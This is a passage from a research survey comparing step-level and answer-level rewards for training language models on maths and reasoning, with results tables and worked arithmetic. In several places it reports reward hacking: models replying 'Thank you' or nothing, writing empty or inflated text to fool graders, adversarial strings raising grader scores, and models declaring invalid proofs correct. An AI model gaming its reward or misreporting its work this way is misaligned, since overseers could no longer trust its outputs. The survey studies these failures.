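Several teams have since tried to make step rewards work. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on OpenAI's step labels, then trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded right answers, the grader's step scores, or both. In the combined runs, the program checked answers for only a tenth of the problems. These are the average scores on five mathematics tests:

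| Model | Before training | Answers only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as answer checks, and combining the two did best. The 5-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak evidence, however, because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a small test on which each problem is worth 2.5 points. On the other four tests, the combined run led by an average of 0.6 points. The corresponding leads for the other two models were about 3.4 points, which is more convincing.

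For each model, the runs had the same number of training steps, but the steps-only runs used half the learning rate. All scores come from each run's best checkpoint. Cheng and colleagues report that the runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy reached with answer checks. The saving in computation must be somewhat smaller, since the grader has to read every chain.

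These results depended on how the step scores were combined. The usual rule in reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, as *DeepSeekMath* does. Cheng and colleagues instead used the lowest of those scores. Suppose a model plans a solution, restates the plan and then makes a wrong calculation:

| Step | Grader's score | Credit under the sum rule | Credit under the minimum rule |
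|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | +0.9 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
| Restate the plan | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Calculate, wrongly | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Under the sum rule, the model can earn credit by planning indefinitely without calculating anything. Runs with this rule failed in a similar way, collapsing at about training step 25. By step 80 their average score was around 30%, well below where the model had started. The minimum rule avoids this by giving earlier reasoning steps no credit if the solution later fails.

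Without answer checks, the minimum rule only delayed reward hacking. In every run that rewarded only reasoning steps, the model eventually found an exploit, in one case at training step 270. It learned to reply with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The grader scores each step using only the text so far, with no indication of whether more will follow, so it gave a harmless opening a high score. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

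*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) tested a grader trained without human step labels, using the same minimum rule. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it beat answer checks by an average of 4 points on three tests. But Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit both this grader and a conventional one before training finished.

A grader can avoid these exploits if it has a correct solution to compare with. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on grade-school problems. Their step reward was the share of the model's intermediate calculations that matched the reference solution, with a penalty for running too long. All the other training settings were identical:

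| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |

Step rewards beat answer rewards by 10 points, or about five standard errors, so random error in the test can't explain the gap. Random variation in training might explain some of it, since each setting appears to have been run only once and the scores don't rise smoothly with the weight on steps. The step reward also used more information, because the program compared each solution with a full human derivation and not just a numerical answer.

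The steps-only model was the most accurate, but its reasoning was the least often valid. On a sample of 45 questions, Palandye and colleagues found valid reasoning in 22% of its chains, compared with 40% for the answers-only model and 60% for the model with a small weight on answers. The steps-only model tended to write long chains that contained many correct calculations but contradicted themselves. Training rewarded each calculation separately, whether or not the whole argument was consistent.

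Step rewards alone did much worse in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026). Its task was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one document. The dataset lists the facts that support each answer, so the researchers could reward a model separately for finding the right evidence and for answering correctly. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% before training, 47.3% with evidence rewards alone, 57.7% with answer rewards alone and 61.4% with both. Evidence rewards added 3.7 points when combined with answer rewards, but finding the evidence was evidently little use to a model that hadn't also learned to answer from it.

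A small reward for reasoning steps may also protect skills that answer rewards damage. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the weight of a step reward from 0 to 1 on logic puzzles while keeping the training budget almost constant. With answer rewards alone, the model became worse than its untrained version at abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation for an observation. A step-reward weight of 0.2 restored the lost ability.

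Some researchers grade the derivation as a whole. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only if the answer was right and a grader found the derivation sound. Although the model received this stricter reward less often, it scored 8.3 points higher on AIME 2024 and 9.1 points higher on AIME 2025 than when it was trained with a reward for the answer alone.

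The improvement is plausible because models often reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Human experts hired for the project found that 17.0% of responses to 2,500 university-level science questions had a correct answer but a flawed derivation.

Mang and colleagues used a separate marking scheme for each problem, designed to penalise faults such as jumping to the right answer without deriving it. They tested the model with 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. The share of problems with at least one attempt that had both a right answer and valid reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and unexplained jumps became 71% less common. Their published figures imply that the share with at least one right answer, whether or not the reasoning was valid, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. Penalising bad reasoning therefore did not reduce the number of problems the model could solve.

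### Grading the rigour of a whole proof

A proof has no final number to check, so the usual outcome reward isn't available. DeepSeek, which had given up on process reward models for R1, built a system that grades the entire argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

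The verifier learned from scores given by mathematicians, so it could earn full reward for correctly giving a bad proof 0 even if the faults it listed did not exist. DeepSeek fixed this by adding another grader, which checks whether the faults exist and justify the score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as judged by this grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

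The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. With the format correct, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assigned score × quality of self-assessment

Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0.5. If the model accurately describes the proof's gap and scores itself 0.5, it receives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24, or 0.62. If it claims that the proof is perfect, its self-assigned score is off by 0.5 and it receives at most 0.50. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1. The model therefore gets the highest reward by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes.

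The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. The system used a lot of computation on each problem. It started with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

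Shao and colleagues do not report a matching model trained only on final answers, so we can't calculate how much the rigour grade changed the score. They say that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and then declare them correct. Their results show that a model can reach a very high level when its training requires arguments that someone can check. Because the prover and verifier came from the same model, they were about equally capable, and the prover never had to simplify its work for a much weaker reader.

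### Gains and losses in one sum

The readability experiments and the step-reward experiments fit into a single sum:

net effect of step supervision = gain from denser feedback − loss from keeping steps readable − loss from wrong or exploited grades

The direct comparisons measure the left side. A readability experiment measures only the middle term on the right. A language-consistency reward doesn't judge whether steps are correct, so it adds neither the gain from grading steps nor the loss from grading them wrongly. The legibility tax isolates that term less well, because a fallible verifier graded the solutions.

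The size of the readability loss alone therefore doesn't determine whether step supervision is worthwhile. If denser feedback adds 4 points, keeping the reasoning readable subtracts 1 and grading errors subtract 6, the model scores 3 points lower overall. If the gain is 8 points, the readability loss is 5 and the grading loss is 1, the model scores 2 points higher.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an idea of how large the first term could be. It found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in responses with right answers, and 49.9% were right in responses with wrong answers. An outcome reward therefore penalises about ten correct steps in a typical 20-step response with a wrong answer. The gain should be smaller on tasks where the reasoning chain has little influence on the answer. On such tasks, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*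 reports that training the model without any reasoning raised accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning.

The HotpotQA experiment is one of the few to measure the loss from imperfect grading. The model scored 61.4% when its step grades came from comparing its evidence with the dataset's own list of supporting facts, and 60.2% when they came from an automatic verifier. Imperfect grading therefore lowered the score by 1.2 points, a third of the gain from perfect step grades.

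None of these experiments isolates the middle term. Most involved small models solving problems in fairly short, ordinary English, so readability probably reduced their performance only slightly. The gains might be smaller in a model that would otherwise drift far from readable text.

### Exploited grades

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems, using only a process reward model's scores for its reasoning steps as the reward. The reward rose above 0.9 out of 1 while accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute 43% of the rise in reward to changes in style.

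The model exploited different graders in different ways. A grader from the company Skywork led it to write elaborate but flawed arguments. One from the Qwen team led it to write almost nothing, since a text with no substance contains no errors. The Qwen grader also kept giving solutions high scores after the researchers replaced the question with an unrelated one.

Graders differed greatly in how easily an attacker could inflate their scores. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. These strings, often made of connecting words such as "Therefore", raised the smallest grader's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same attack barely changed the scores of a larger grader from the same company, and it lowered the Qwen grader's scores. The training experiment was also a harsh test, because AIME problems were so hard for this model that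 it had few correct solutions to learn from.

The usual defence is to let the answer check override the step grades. *VeriGate* argues for this on the grounds that the answer check is reliable, while a learned grader can be biased and badly calibrated. In *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), the model gets credit for meeting a checklist of reasoning criteria only if its answer is right. When the researchers removed that condition, the model wrote longer and longer responses that met more of the criteria, but its answers remained poor.

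Withholding all credit from failed chains also discards information about their sound steps. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a compromise that subtracts the wrong chains' average step score from each wrong chain's score. If two wrong chains score 0.9 and 0.5, they receive +0.2 and −0.2. The better chain still receives more, but wrong chains as a group get no bonus for sounding fluent.

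### Valid steps that a grader rejects

Answer checks offer less protection against the opposite mistake, in which the grader rejects a valid step. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it accepts all 40 steps of a correct chain is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times:

share of correct chains with at least one rejected step = 1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%

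More than half of the perfectly correct chains would have a step marked wrong. The share rises quickly with the length of the chain:

| Valid steps wrongly rejected | 10 steps | 40 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | over 99.9% |

To flag no more than 5% of correct 40-step chains, the grader could reject only about one valid step in 780.

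How much a false rejection matters depends on how the developer turns grades into rewards. If the reward is the average of the step grades, as in the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, one false rejection in 40 steps lowers it by only 2.5%. Under the minimum rule, the same mistake makes the whole chain count as wrong. Uesato and colleagues' labels lie in between, because they treat every step after the first mistake as wrong. Under that convention, a grader that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps would mark an average of 32% of the steps in a correct 40-step chain as wrong.

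False rejections also do more damage as the model improves. Suppose all 16 of its attempts at a question are correct and soundly reasoned. Answer checks alone would then provide no training signal. Under the minimum rule, the grader would still flag about nine of the 16 chains. GRPO would give the flagged chains an advantage of about −0.9 and the others about +1.1, so the entire training signal would come from the grader's mistakes.

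Random mistakes of this kind slow learning but should roughly cancel out over many questions. Consistent mistakes are worse, because if a grader always rejects a certain valid step, training will steadily teach the model to avoid it, even if fewer chains are affected than the 55% figure suggests.

Graders seem most likely to make consistent mistakes on unfamiliar methods. A learned grader is trained on labelled examples of ordinary solutions, so it may misjudge anything unlike them. The people who label those examples can pass on the same bias. Lightman and colleagues asked annotators to mark a step as negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and a strange but valid step could easily seem unreasonable. The method of Palandye and colleagues has the bias built in, since a correct calculation earns no reward if the reference solution doesn't contain it. If Sullivan and Koller are right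 that new behaviour also brings odd wording, the grader would also have to judge oddly worded steps.

Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of ordinary steps and 10% of steps from an unfamiliar method. The chance that it wrongly rejects at least one step in a 40-step solution is 55% if all the steps are ordinary, and 81% if 10 of them come from the unfamiliar method. If the model receives a reward only when the answer is right and every step passes, 81% of its successful uses of the new method will receive no reward.

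Better graders can reduce this problem. In the PRIME experiments, a grader's accuracy in judging whole solutions strongly predicted how much the model trained with it improved. The most accurate grader that Wang and colleagues tested was right 88.6% of the time on solutions they had selected for being hard to judge. DeepSeek uses a second grader to catch invented faults, and for each problem its system fully solved, the proof passed all 64 checks. A valid proof would do that only 27% of the time if each check had a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting it. But the system kept revising its proofs until they passed or time ran out, so some revisions may have removed valid steps that the verifier rejected.

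Adding the step grade to the answer reward, instead of requiring both a right answer and approved steps, protects a new method when it first appears. If only one chain out of 16 finds the right answer and the others earn nothing, its advantage is +3.9 whether or not the grader approves of its steps. The protection weakens once familiar methods also succeed. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and clean steps earn another 0.5. Five chains find the right answer by a familiar method and pass the step grade, one finds it by a new method but is wrongly flagged, and ten earn nothing. The familiar chains each have an advantage of +1.4 and the new one has +0.7, although all six are equally correct.
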